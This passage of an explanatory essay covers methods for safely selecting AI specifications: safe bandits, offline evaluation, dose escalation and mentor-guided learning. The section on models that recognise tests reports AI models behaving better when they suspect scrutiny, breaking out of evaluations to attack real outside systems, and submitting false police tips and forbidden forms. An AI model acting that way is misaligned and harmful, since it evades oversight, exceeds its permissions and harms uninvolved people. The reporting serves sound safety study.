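$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t},\; \nu_{a_t} - \tau\right)$$

where μ\* is the usefulness of the best candidate within the limit. Extra usefulness can't cancel a breach, because the larger of the two shortfalls counts. Chen and colleagues proved that both this regret and the expected number of times the selector uses an unsafe candidate grow only with the logarithm of *T*.

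In the medicines example, an approximate solution of their formula for 100,000 conversations predicts that the selector uses C about 3,900 times before dropping it, which injures about 16 people. Most of the other conversations go to B. In total, about 35 people are seriously harmed, which is below the operator's limit of 50 and a tenth of the number harmed under ordinary UCB. A pessimistic selector with no information about similarity would have used A throughout, harming about 10 people but giving users some 20,000 fewer helpful answers.

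That comparison makes the optimistic selector look better than it is, because it assumes that the selector learns of each harm at once. With the four-week delay in hospital records, the optimistic selector would use C for most of the first 28,000 conversations and injure about 100 people before the first record arrived. A delay makes a pessimistic selector slower to admit new candidates but causes no injuries.

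The regret formula also gives very little weight to rare harms. A conversation under A counts as a loss of 0.20, because A is less helpful than B. A conversation under C counts as a loss of only 0.0035, the amount by which its harm rate exceeds the limit. The separate bound on unsafe uses is therefore more informative for an operator. Chen and colleagues, who had clinical trials in mind, argue that a small excess of a side effect such as nausea is worth accepting for a few patients if it helps find a good drug. Their argument is reasonable for nausea but not for a harm as severe as liver failure.

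### A trusted region of familiar cases

Liaw and Plaut proved that safe learning is impossible when every input is very unfamiliar. For less extreme cases, they give an algorithm that combines the two attitudes. As before, the agent either commits to an existing policy, such as answering under C, or abstains, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is.

The algorithm works as follows:

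1. Draw a trusted region around the origin with radius ln *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.
2. Divide the region into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length *w* = *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of features that describe an input.
3. Abstain whenever an input falls outside all the bins.
4. Inside a bin, commit and record the reward, until the evidence shows that committing there does harm. From then on, abstain in that bin permanently.

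The evidence is sufficient when

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

where *μ̂*_B is the average reward so far in bin *B*. The margin *γ* shrinks with the number of commitments *k*_B, and the last term allows for differences between inputs in the same bin. The agent is thus pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs and optimistic about familiar ones.

For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, expected regret is at most of the order of

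$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\,1-1/(n+2)} \;+\; \bar\nu(\ln T)\,T$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and *ν̄*(ln *T*) is the probability that an input lies at least ln *T* from the origin. The second term is the price of declining unfamiliar questions that the policy would have answered well. Both terms grow more slowly than *T*, but sometimes only just. With two features the first grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), and with the 256 that CCLUB uses for prompts it would grow as *T*^(257/258).

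The algorithm allows mistakes that are, in Liaw and Plaut's words, "bad but not catastrophic". Inside the region, a single commitment can lose almost *L* times the distance from the origin, and the agent may have to make such mistakes in every bin because it doesn't use evidence from one bin in another. With two features and 100,000 conversations, the region has a radius of 11.5 and contains about 130,000 bins. If questions were spread evenly across it, the agent would answer nearly all of them without having learned anything from the others.

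The region's size also depends on *T* rather than on results, so good results near the edge never enlarge it. Liaw and Plaut suggest improving the algorithm by sharing evidence between neighbouring bins and by expanding the region. They also note that the algorithm needs to know *L* and σ in advance, and that real inputs may drift.

### Limiting the actual outcome

The limits so far apply to averages, and an acceptable average can hide a wide spread. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, set the limit on the cost that actually occurs in each round. Their setting resembles choosing a dose. A patient with features *X* arrives, the selector picks a dose *a* between 0 and 1, and the benefit and the side effects both increase with a known function *g*(*a*). Random variation increases with it too, so a larger dose is also less predictable. A dose is permissible if

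$$g(a)\left(X^\top\mu + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

where *X*ᵀμ is the patient's average sensitivity to side effects and κ measures the random variation. Any dose that passes keeps the actual cost below τ with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the selector doesn't know μ, it uses the most pessimistic value consistent with the data, while remaining optimistic about benefits. Regret still grows at about the rate of √*T*.

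In simulations with ten different limits, the selector exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A method that limited only the average exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds. The researchers also ran their selector on data from ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the quantity to limit, but they have not yet tested it on patients.

For a yes-or-no harm such as a hospital admission, the new kind of limit adds little, because keeping the outcome below τ with probability 1 − δ means keeping the harm rate below δ. It would help with harms that vary in degree, such as how far a recommended dose exceeds the safe maximum. The method needs no separate baseline, because a dose of zero causes no harm in the model. The medicines assistant has no harmless option, since even a referral makes some people wait too long.

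### How medicine raises a dose

Doctors were admitting untested options step by step long before these algorithms existed. The first human trial of a cancer drug usually looks for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, traditionally with the "3+3" design. Researchers choose a series of increasing doses in advance. The lowest is far below any dose they expect to be harmful, traditionally a tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice. The second dose may be double the first, but the proportional increases shrink until each dose is only about a third higher than the one before.

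Three patients receive the lowest dose, and the researchers wait, typically three or four weeks, to see whether any of them has a side effect severe enough to count as "dose-limiting". If none does, the next three patients receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have one, the researchers stop raising the dose, and the next lower dose becomes the provisional maximum.

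At a dose that severely affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of moving up is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^5$$

This is 91% when *p* is 0.1, 49% when it is 0.3 and 17% when it is 0.5. The rule is crude and ignores results at other doses. Newer designs, such as the continual reassessment method, fit a curve to all the results and give each patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a target. Chen and colleagues describe a bandit version with the same aim.

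An operator could copy this design's low starting point, its shrinking steps, and above all its rule that nobody moves up until the results are in, but not its group size. Cancer trials accept severe side effects in perhaps a quarter of patients, so a few people are enough to reveal a bad dose. Candidate C, which seriously harms 0.4% of users, would pass a 3+3 test 99.98% of the time. Each step for the medicines assistant would need tens of thousands of conversations.

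Doses also come in an order, so if one is too toxic, every higher dose is too, and a trial can rule out the higher doses without giving them to anyone. If a dose gives a good result, a slightly higher one is unlikely to be deadly, though the result doesn't prove it safe. Chen and colleagues note that this reasoning works for a trial of one drug but not for a comparison of different drugs. Candidate specifications may be more like different drugs than different doses of one drug.

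### What makes two specifications similar?

Difference in wording is a bad measure of the distance between two prompts, because a small edit can greatly change the rate of harm. Suppose B contains the instruction "Never work out a personal dose." Deleting "Never" turns B into something close to C, and the rate of serious harm rises from 2 to 40 per 10,000. If distance is the number of changed words, *L* must be at least 38 per word. A has only 3.3 to spare, so SafeOpt could not admit any prompt that differs from A by even one word. With a smaller *L*, it might admit C. Real chatbots can be just as sensitive to changes in their instructions. For example, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025 after such a change.

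Comparing meanings instead of words would catch the missing "Never", but not a sentence that the model interprets in an unexpected way. CCLUB describes prompts by qualities such as caution, which comes closer to describing the model's behaviour. But Zhang and colleagues calculate these descriptions from the prompt's text, so a model that ignores half its instructions gets the same description as one that follows them all.

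A better measure is what the model does under each prompt. An operator can run two prompts on the same past questions, without sending the answers to anyone, and compare the results. Let *D* be the share of conversations in which switching from prompt *a* to prompt *b* changes the answer, beyond the variation that the model shows under a single prompt. If prompts affect users only through the answers, the two harm rates can differ by at most

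$$|h_a - h_b| \le c\,D(a,b)$$

where *c* is the highest chance that any one answer does serious harm. This has the same form as SafeOpt's assumption, with *c* in place of *L*, but here it follows from the definitions.

The difficulty is now in setting *c*. If the operator knows nothing about the answers, *c* is 1, and the selector can admit only prompts that change at most 3.3 answers in 10,000. If a pharmacist can vouch that any answer taken from a medicine's leaflet does serious harm at most once in 1,000 times, the selector could admit a prompt that gives leaflet information for a third of questions and refers the rest. Getting from A to B would take about three intermediate prompts if each new prompt runs for 100,000 conversations and the harms turn out as expected. At 1,000 conversations a day, this would take most of a year.

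If the pharmacist vouched for tailored doses on the same terms and was wrong, the first step would be a prompt that works out doses for a third of users. That prompt would cause about 14 serious harms per 10,000 conversations, nearly three times the limit. Measurements show how much a new prompt changes behaviour, but someone still has to judge how dangerous those changes could be.

The comparison can also miss rare failures. If a prompt produces dangerous advice in one conversation out of 5,000, a test on 1,000 past questions has about an 82% chance of not showing it. An average can hide a change confined to one group, such as parents asking about children's doses, so the operator should measure *D* separately for each group in which a mistake would be serious. These measurements apply only to the model version tested, because an upgrade can make the responses to two prompts differ more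 even if the prompts stay the same.

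## Judging a specification before it acts on anyone

With budgets and safe sets, an operator learns about harm from people who have already received an answer. The operator can learn a good deal before then through offline evaluation, which means judging a candidate specification before it acts on real users. A specification does harm when the model writes something under it and a person then acts on that text. Producing the text doesn't require a user, so offline evaluation can show in detail what the model would write. To learn how the text would affect people, the operator has to rely on expert opinion, a simulation or records of earlier users.

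### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the operator does | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Puts prepared questions to the model under the candidate and grades the answers | How often answers break the grader's criteria, on questions like these |
| Simulated users | Has a language model play the user for a whole conversation | How the assistant behaves over several turns, if real users act like the simulated ones |
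| Reweighted logs | Counts each past conversation more or less heavily, depending on how likely the candidate was to give the same answer | What would have happened to past users, for the kinds of answer the log contains |
| Silent run | Puts today's real questions to the candidate too, but sends users only the answers of the prompt in service | What the candidate would write to current users |

Only the log contains outcomes. A silent run has the most realistic questions, but it is accurate only for the first reply, since the user's next message responds to the answer the service actually sent. Some harms also don't appear in the text, such as the harm candidate A causes by making people wait.

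### Reweighting old conversations

Suppose the medicines assistant has been choosing at random between two kinds of answer, giving a referral 90% of the time and leaflet information 10%. The operator wants to know how a new candidate that gives each kind half the time would do. Leaflet answers are five times as common under the new candidate as in the log, so each logged leaflet answer counts as 5. Each logged referral counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

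The general formula, as Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, give it, is

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the question in conversation *i*, *a*ᵢ the answer and *r*ᵢ the reward. The logged system gave that answer with probability *p*ᵢ, and the candidate π would give it with probability π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

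If the log has 1,000 conversations, in which 450 of the 900 referrals and 70 of the 100 leaflet answers helped, the estimate is (450 × 0.56 + 70 × 5)/1,000, or 60%. This is correct because referrals help 50% of the time, leaflet answers help 70% of the time, and the candidate specification gives each half the time.

Counting serious harms instead of helpful answers gives a very noisy estimate of the harm rate. The true rate is 1.5 per 10,000. A single hospital admission among the leaflet answers would count as five, so the estimate would be at least 50 per 10,000. If the log contained no admissions, the estimate would be zero.

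The method fails for behaviour that the log never contains. If a candidate refers half of all users and works out a tailored dose for the rest, the tailored half adds nothing to the sum, because no conversation in the log has a tailored dose. On average, the formula would underestimate both helpfulness, at 25% instead of 62.5%, and serious harm, at 0.5 per 10,000 instead of 20.5. For C, which always tailors the dose, the estimated harm rate is exactly zero. An operator can detect the problem because the weights should average about 1, and in the first example they average 0.5. But the operator can't correct the estimate without assuming something about how tailored doses compare with the answers in the log.

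Language models make this worse because they seldom write the same text twice. If a new prompt made every word of a 200-word answer 5% less likely, the weight on the whole answer would be 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The operator could treat all answers of one kind as equivalent, as in the example, but then a leaflet answer that omits a crucial warning would count the same as one that includes it.

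### Deploying only what the log supports

Jagerman and colleagues turned this estimate into a deployment rule called the Safe Exploration Algorithm. It applies to contextual bandits in general, and they tested it on classifying and ranking documents.

The algorithm starts with a deployed baseline policy and records each context, action and reward, along with the action's probability. It trains a new policy on this log without exposing anyone to it. After every round, it calculates a lower bound on the new policy's average reward and an upper bound on the current policy's. It deploys the new policy only if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound. The algorithm then logs the new policy's actions too, so later estimates can cover behaviour that the baseline rarely showed.

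The bounds lie on either side of the reweighted average, at a distance of

$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{t-1}}$$

where *b* is the largest value that one reweighted result can take and *V* is the variance of those results. If the log includes an action that the old policy took only 1% of the time, *b* can be 100, and the margin stays wide for a long time.

Jagerman and colleagues proved that, at any given time, the algorithm avoids deploying a policy worse than the current one with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90% for the δ they used. This guarantee applies to a single point in time, and the chance of a mistake can grow over many checks. The proof also assumes the new policy was fixed in advance, but the algorithm trains and checks it on the same log, which tends to make the policy look better than it is.

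No mistake of this kind occurred in the experiments. The researchers converted labelled datasets into bandit problems and simulated the users' clicks. After 1,000 rounds of one classification task, the algorithm had gained nothing over its baseline, while Thompson sampling was 172 correct answers ahead of the baseline. After a million rounds, the algorithm was about 338,000 ahead and Thompson sampling 353,000, so the caution reduced the gain by about 4%. With nearly random clicks, the algorithm never deployed anything new on two of the three ranking datasets, while ordinary online learning improved. On the third, online learning fell below the baseline early on and the algorithm did not.

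A variant that compared the two averages without the margins also stayed at or above the baseline throughout, and it often earned more. That is a reasonable argument for dropping the margins when a mistake results in a badly ordered list of search results.

Estimates of rare injuries must include margins of error, and making those margins narrow enough takes a great deal of data. Suppose the operator applied the same formula to serious harm, with leaflet answers making up 10% of the log. Showing with 95% confidence that B stays below 5 harms per 10,000 would take about 600,000 logged conversations, or about 20 months of traffic. Before the log could support B, the assistant would already have run most of the trial, giving leaflet answers to about 60,000 people, around 12 of whom would have come to serious harm.

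### Trying disastrous options under supervision

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a model that separates learning from use. In the first phase, the learner may choose disastrous options and see the results, because the situations are simulated or human overseers evaluate the choices without carrying them out. In the second phase, it must choose one option that almost never causes a disaster. The model concerns abstract options, but written specifications fit it well, since a pharmacist can read a dangerous dose in one without anyone taking it.

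Let *R* be an option's ordinary reward, at most *b*, let *C* be its risk of catastrophe, and let τ be a small number that expresses how little risk is tolerable. The option is then worth *R* − *C*/τ. If the learner tests *K* options on randomly chosen situations, a standard method needs a number of tests of the order of

$$\frac{K\,(b+1/\tau)^2\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to find one within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ. With *b* = 1 and τ at 5 in 10,000, the squared factor is about 4 million.

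Taylor's idea is to test where disasters are likely. Suppose C seriously harms only people with kidney disease, who ask 1% of the questions, and 40% of the doses it gives them are dangerous. A random test of 100 questions would probably produce no dangerous answers, while 100 questions from people with kidney disease would produce about 40. Multiplying that 40% by the group's 1% share of real traffic gives the overall rate of dangerous answers, 40 per 10,000. This is the reweighting formula applied to questions instead of answers.

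If the learner also caps the penalty for any one result, the squared factor becomes

$$\bigl(b + a(\varepsilon + b)\bigr)^2$$

which no longer depends on τ. With *a* = 10 and a small ε, it is about 121. The number *a* measures how good the learner's guess about the location of the danger has to be. Every dangerous situation must appear in the tests at least 1/*a* times as often as its true share of the danger. An operator who suspected children's doses and tested only those would violate this condition for any *a*, and would pass C.

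The proof also requires that the learner know how common each situation is in real use, and that at least one option carry no risk of catastrophe. All three medicines prompts carry some risk. The first phase must be harmless as well. If the system can act outside its simulation, letting it fail during that phase is too dangerous.

### Whether the model obeys the text

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested offline whether models follow the written specifications their own developers publish. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and had GPT-4.1 write test questions for each one. During this process, a judge scored answers to the questions from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept 20 questions per statement, spread evenly across the scores. They put the resulting 2,360 questions to 16 models from six developers, and language models judged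 whether each answer complied.

When each developer's model both answered the questions and judged the answers, Anthropic's complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. All these models are now well behind the state of the art. The figures also don't estimate how often the models disobey in ordinary use, since the researchers deliberately chose questions that produced both good and bad answers. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same questions, or candidate specifications on the same model.

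The judges sometimes followed the wording too closely. OpenAI's specification required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. Most models scored badly on this statement. In one case the judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the specification. A selector that learned from these verdicts would favour a candidate that left out the CPR instructions.

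Scoring rules can also let usefulness make up for safety violations, which a limit is supposed to prevent. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,500 prompts and 103 rules for settings such as health education and children's stories. An answer that breaks any safety rule scores zero. A safe answer scores 0.3 plus up to 0.7 for following the other rules. A candidate that breaks a safety rule in one answer out of ten, but is otherwise perfect, therefore averages 0.9, which is higher than the 0.65 averaged by a candidate that is always safe but follows only half of the other rules.

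### Searching for a prompt within set limits

An operator can also use offline tests to write candidates, not only to grade them. Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, describe a method that looks for the most useful system prompt whose measured costs all stay below thresholds chosen in advance. It keeps a pool of prompts, tests them, and has a language model rewrite the promising ones in the light of their failures. It ranks each prompt *p* by

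$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(C_i(p) - \tau_i\bigr)$$

where *R* is task performance, *C*ᵢ is a cost and τᵢ its threshold. After each round, CAPO raises the weight λᵢ if the best prompt exceeded the threshold and lowers it if there was room to spare. In the main experiments, a prompt that passed 45% of customers to a human when the limit was 35% would raise that weight by 0.4.

This is an advance on CCLUB, which takes its weight from outside. But in a finite pool, a weighted sum can miss the best permitted candidate whatever the weights. CAPO's analysis avoids this problem by treating prompts as points in a smooth, continuous space. In practice, CAPO depends on the rewriting to produce a prompt that fits.

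Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using simulated customers and two models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. They set limits on transfers to human staff, unnecessary tool use and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of model and task type. The starting prompt and two rival methods each met every limit in one combination, and a third rival did so in none. With GPT-5.1, CAPO raised the success rate from 60% to 75% on the telecoms tasks but lowered it from 55% to 45% on the airline tasks, although Dong and colleagues write that its best permitted prompts were never less accurate than the starting prompt.

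A separate chatbot test included a limit on refusing harmless requests. CAPO cut these refusals from 17.2% to 7.8%, and the model refused every harmful request in the final test. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 89.8%.

The final tests used only 20 airline tasks, 40 tasks for each of the other two companies, and 128 harmful requests. With GPT-5-mini, the chosen airline prompt scored 104.9 for unnecessary tool use against a limit of 105, so one different conversation could have put it over the limit. Even zero failures in 128 requests would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 2.3%. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the limits on a test set doesn't guarantee meeting them in wider use, and that prompt optimisation doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions. They also set most of the limits relative to the starting prompt's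 performance, so a prompt could meet them and still be unsafe.

### Rare harms and unfamiliar users

An operator could test a candidate offline on far more than the 6,000 conversations needed to support a limit of 5 serious harms per 10,000, and would pay only for computing. The difficulty is grading the answers. Suppose 5 answers in 10,000 are dangerous and an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. A pharmacist would then have to read about 105 flagged answers to find the 5 dangerous ones, which would take an afternoon. But if the judge doesn't recognise a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more tests won't reveal it.

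Real users may also ask different things from the people the tests represent, or react differently. Dong and colleagues examined one version of this problem by optimising an airline prompt on some groups of tasks and testing it on others. The prompt stayed within all three limits, with a modest loss of performance, but all the tasks came from one benchmark with simulated customers. A simulated user can ask about a child's dose, but any simulation of what a frightened parent does after reading the answer rests on a guess.

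### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report published with the model and quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic tested it in scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations and withheld the full results. In a later report, quoted by Upstox, Anthropic found that suspecting scrutiny had a "moderate effect" on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic still thought that its other evidence, including tests of the model's internal workings and pilot deployments, would reveal important problems.

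If the effect were equally strong under every candidate, a comparison could still rank them correctly, but each estimated harm rate would be too low to show reliably whether a candidate stays within a set limit. A silent run reduces the problem because the questions come from real people and the model has little sign that nobody will receive its answers.

A model can also be more dangerous when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking evaluations in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, when they were actually online. The models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing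 partner.

In the January 2026 case, an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its intended target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried and failed eight times to leave the exercise, then attacked an outside machine it mistook for part of the challenge. It gained administrator access and viewed one person's private information. The possibility that the machine belonged to someone unconnected with the test came up in only 1% of its reasoning.

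### Tests that reach the outside world

Milder cases came from evaluations that deliberately used live websites, and from Anthropic's everyday use of its models. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they should not have, reached restricted data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

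Several of the cases resemble faults in written specifications. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that it had seen someone matching the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In another evaluation, the instructions told it to stop before the final submission, but it still submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page.

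The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found it more than two months later, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The delay matters as much as the tip for an operator that plans to test candidates offline, because people outside the test had no reason to expect it to affect them and those running it weren't looking for victims.

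Testing for rare failures increases this exposure. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to catch unusual behaviour. If each run can reach real websites, any unusual failure can reach them too. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

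Sealing a test off from the real world makes it less like real use, and a poor imitation can cause trouble. One unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. If the medicines assistant could book appointments or order prescriptions, the operator would have to replace those tools with working imitations before a silent run. Otherwise the candidate might order real medicine for someone who never saw its answer.

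## Asking a person when the specifications leave doubt

A silent run produces the text a candidate would have sent, but someone who knows medicines still has to judge whether that text is dangerous. If that person is available while the service runs, the selector can ask before it acts. It then learns what is safe from advice instead of injuries, so the premise that only use reveals harm no longer holds. Researchers call the adviser a mentor, who may be a pharmacist or a program already known to be safe. They proved the results below for agents that choose actions, not for written specifications.

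### Multiplying the chances

Plaut and colleagues set out the basic model in 2024. In each round *t*, the agent sees an input *x*ₜ, such as a user's question. It either acts alone or asks the mentor, who demonstrates what they would do with that input. If no catastrophe has happened yet, the resulting action *y*ₜ avoids one in that round with probability μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ). The agent gets all its information from the mentor and never observes this probability, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

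The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.02% in every round, candidate B's rate of serious harm. The average chance of avoiding disaster is 99.98%, but the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is 0.9998^10,000, or about 13.5%. To get through with 95% probability, the agent would need a risk of about 1 in 195,000 per round. An average can also rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that is perfectly safe in 9,999 rounds and certain to cause a disaster in the other one has a higher average, 99.99%, but no chance of getting through all 10,000.

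Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

The guarantee is useful only if the mentor is likely to avoid harm throughout. If the pharmacist's own advice led to one serious harm in 10,000 conversations, the pharmacist would have less than a 0.005% chance of getting through 100,000 without any. The selector's regret could then never exceed 0.005%, however dangerous it was. Plaut and colleagues prove a similar bound for the sum of the chances, which suits the medicines assistant better. The difference between the pharmacist's sum and the selector's is the expected number of extra harms, which also approaches zero.

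### Why a mentor is not enough

In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero has regret approaching 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a disaster that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

In their proof, Plaut and colleagues use random numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs, with two possible actions, and cut the range into equal sections. In each section, one action carries no risk, and the other's risk is zero at the edges and highest in the middle. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

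Suppose an agent faces a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of harm. If the agent asks a person 1,000 times, it leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess there. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and these small risks add up, so its chance of finishing without causing harm is about 1 in 77,000.

A pharmacist who behaved like the mentor in this proof would switch between answering and referring thousands of times as a patient's age rose from 0 to 100. Real advice is more regular, and the positive result depends on that regularity.

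### When advice is enough

Plaut and colleagues need two conditions. One is that advice carries over to similar cases, which they call local generalization. If π(*x*) is what the mentor would do with input *x*, then for any two inputs

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

In words, using the advice for *x′* in case *x* adds little risk if the cases are close together. The other condition is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class of policies that the agent knows and could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class's VC dimension, a common measure of how hard it is to learn, is the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every combination of answers. Rules of the form "refer anyone younger than a certain age" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule refers a 40-year-old and answers a 20-year-old.

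A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on a few values. If an adversary picks the inputs, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension. This requirement is stricter, and even the age rules don't meet it when age is a continuous number.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every policy in the class, or in a finite approximation of it, a weight.
2. In a small random share of rounds, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
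3. In the other rounds, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Look for a similar stored case in which the mentor took that action. If there is none, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the action.

The weights limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy, and the search for a similar case limits how much harm each departure can do. With inputs described by *n* features, regret is at most of the order of *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) log *T*, and the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)).

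These rates are slow. With two features and all constants ignored, the agent would ask about 32,000 times in 100,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day and five minutes per question, that is about 27 hours of pharmacist time every day. After all 100,000 conversations, the bound on regret would still be above 1, so it would guarantee nothing. With 256 features, the agent would ask in about 99% of conversations.

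Unlike SafeOpt, the agent doesn't need the value of *L*. But the bound on harm is proportional to *L*, so an operator who doesn't know *L* can't tell how much protection the bound gives for a run of a given length.

### When an action changes what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs regardless of their earlier actions. A year later, Plaut and colleagues extended the results to settings where actions change later states, there are no resets, and mistakes may be irreversible. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the rewards each collects along its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1.

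The proof has three steps. The first converts an ordinary learning algorithm, which receives the right answer after every round, into one that asks in a random fraction of rounds. The second adds the search for a similar case, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The catastrophe guarantee holds for every possible set of chances μ at once because the agent never sees them, so Plaut and colleagues can choose chances that represent the agent drifting away from the states the mentor would have reached. The loss of reward is at most *T* + 1 times the bound on catastrophe.

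Both regret and the number of questions grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), so the average loss per round approaches zero. This implies more here than in a bandit problem, because an agent in Hell loses reward in every later round, so its probability of ending up there must also approach zero. But if a user dies and the service continues as before, the loss of reward may be confined to one round. For such harms the operator has to rely on the separate catastrophe guarantee, which the same algorithm satisfies.

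Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance between situations, takes a lot of computation, and starts with no data. They expect that an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. A health service might already have such a set in its pharmacists' past answers.

### Agents that reason about possible worlds

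Earlier work gave the agent a list of hypotheses about the world and had it update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite list, in which each hypothesis describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. It also assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value and has at least some small probability of taking the best action.

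As in Thompson sampling, the agent periodically draws a hypothesis and follows the policy that would be best under it. It discards hypotheses that become too improbable. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates, and the adviser acts in its place.

This agent can outperform its adviser. For example, a pharmacist might refer nearly everyone but occasionally give a healthy adult the leaflet information, which is the better answer. Once the agent is sure that the pharmacist sometimes does this, it knows the action is safe and can take it every time. The number of times it delegates to the adviser grows as the fourth root of the effective time horizon, so a run 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many delegations. These results require the true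 hypothesis to be on the list and the numbers of states and actions to be finite. They also assume that the pharmacist never takes an unsafe action, because the agent may then treat that action as safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer could simulate. The agent keeps the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst result across those worlds is best. To decide whether to ask its mentor, it samples one possible world and one possible description of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result beats its own worst-case estimate by a random margin, or if that estimate is zero.

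They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the assistant giving a child an adult dose. For any such event *E* that is not too hard to compute, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

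$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}$$

Here *w* is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world. The proof uses a second world, identical to the true one until *E* happens, after which reward is zero forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can distinguish the two worlds, so their relative probability stays at its initial value, *c*_E. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second world and expects nothing good from causing *E*. Nobody has to name the event in advance, so the result covers harms that a specification's writers never thought of.

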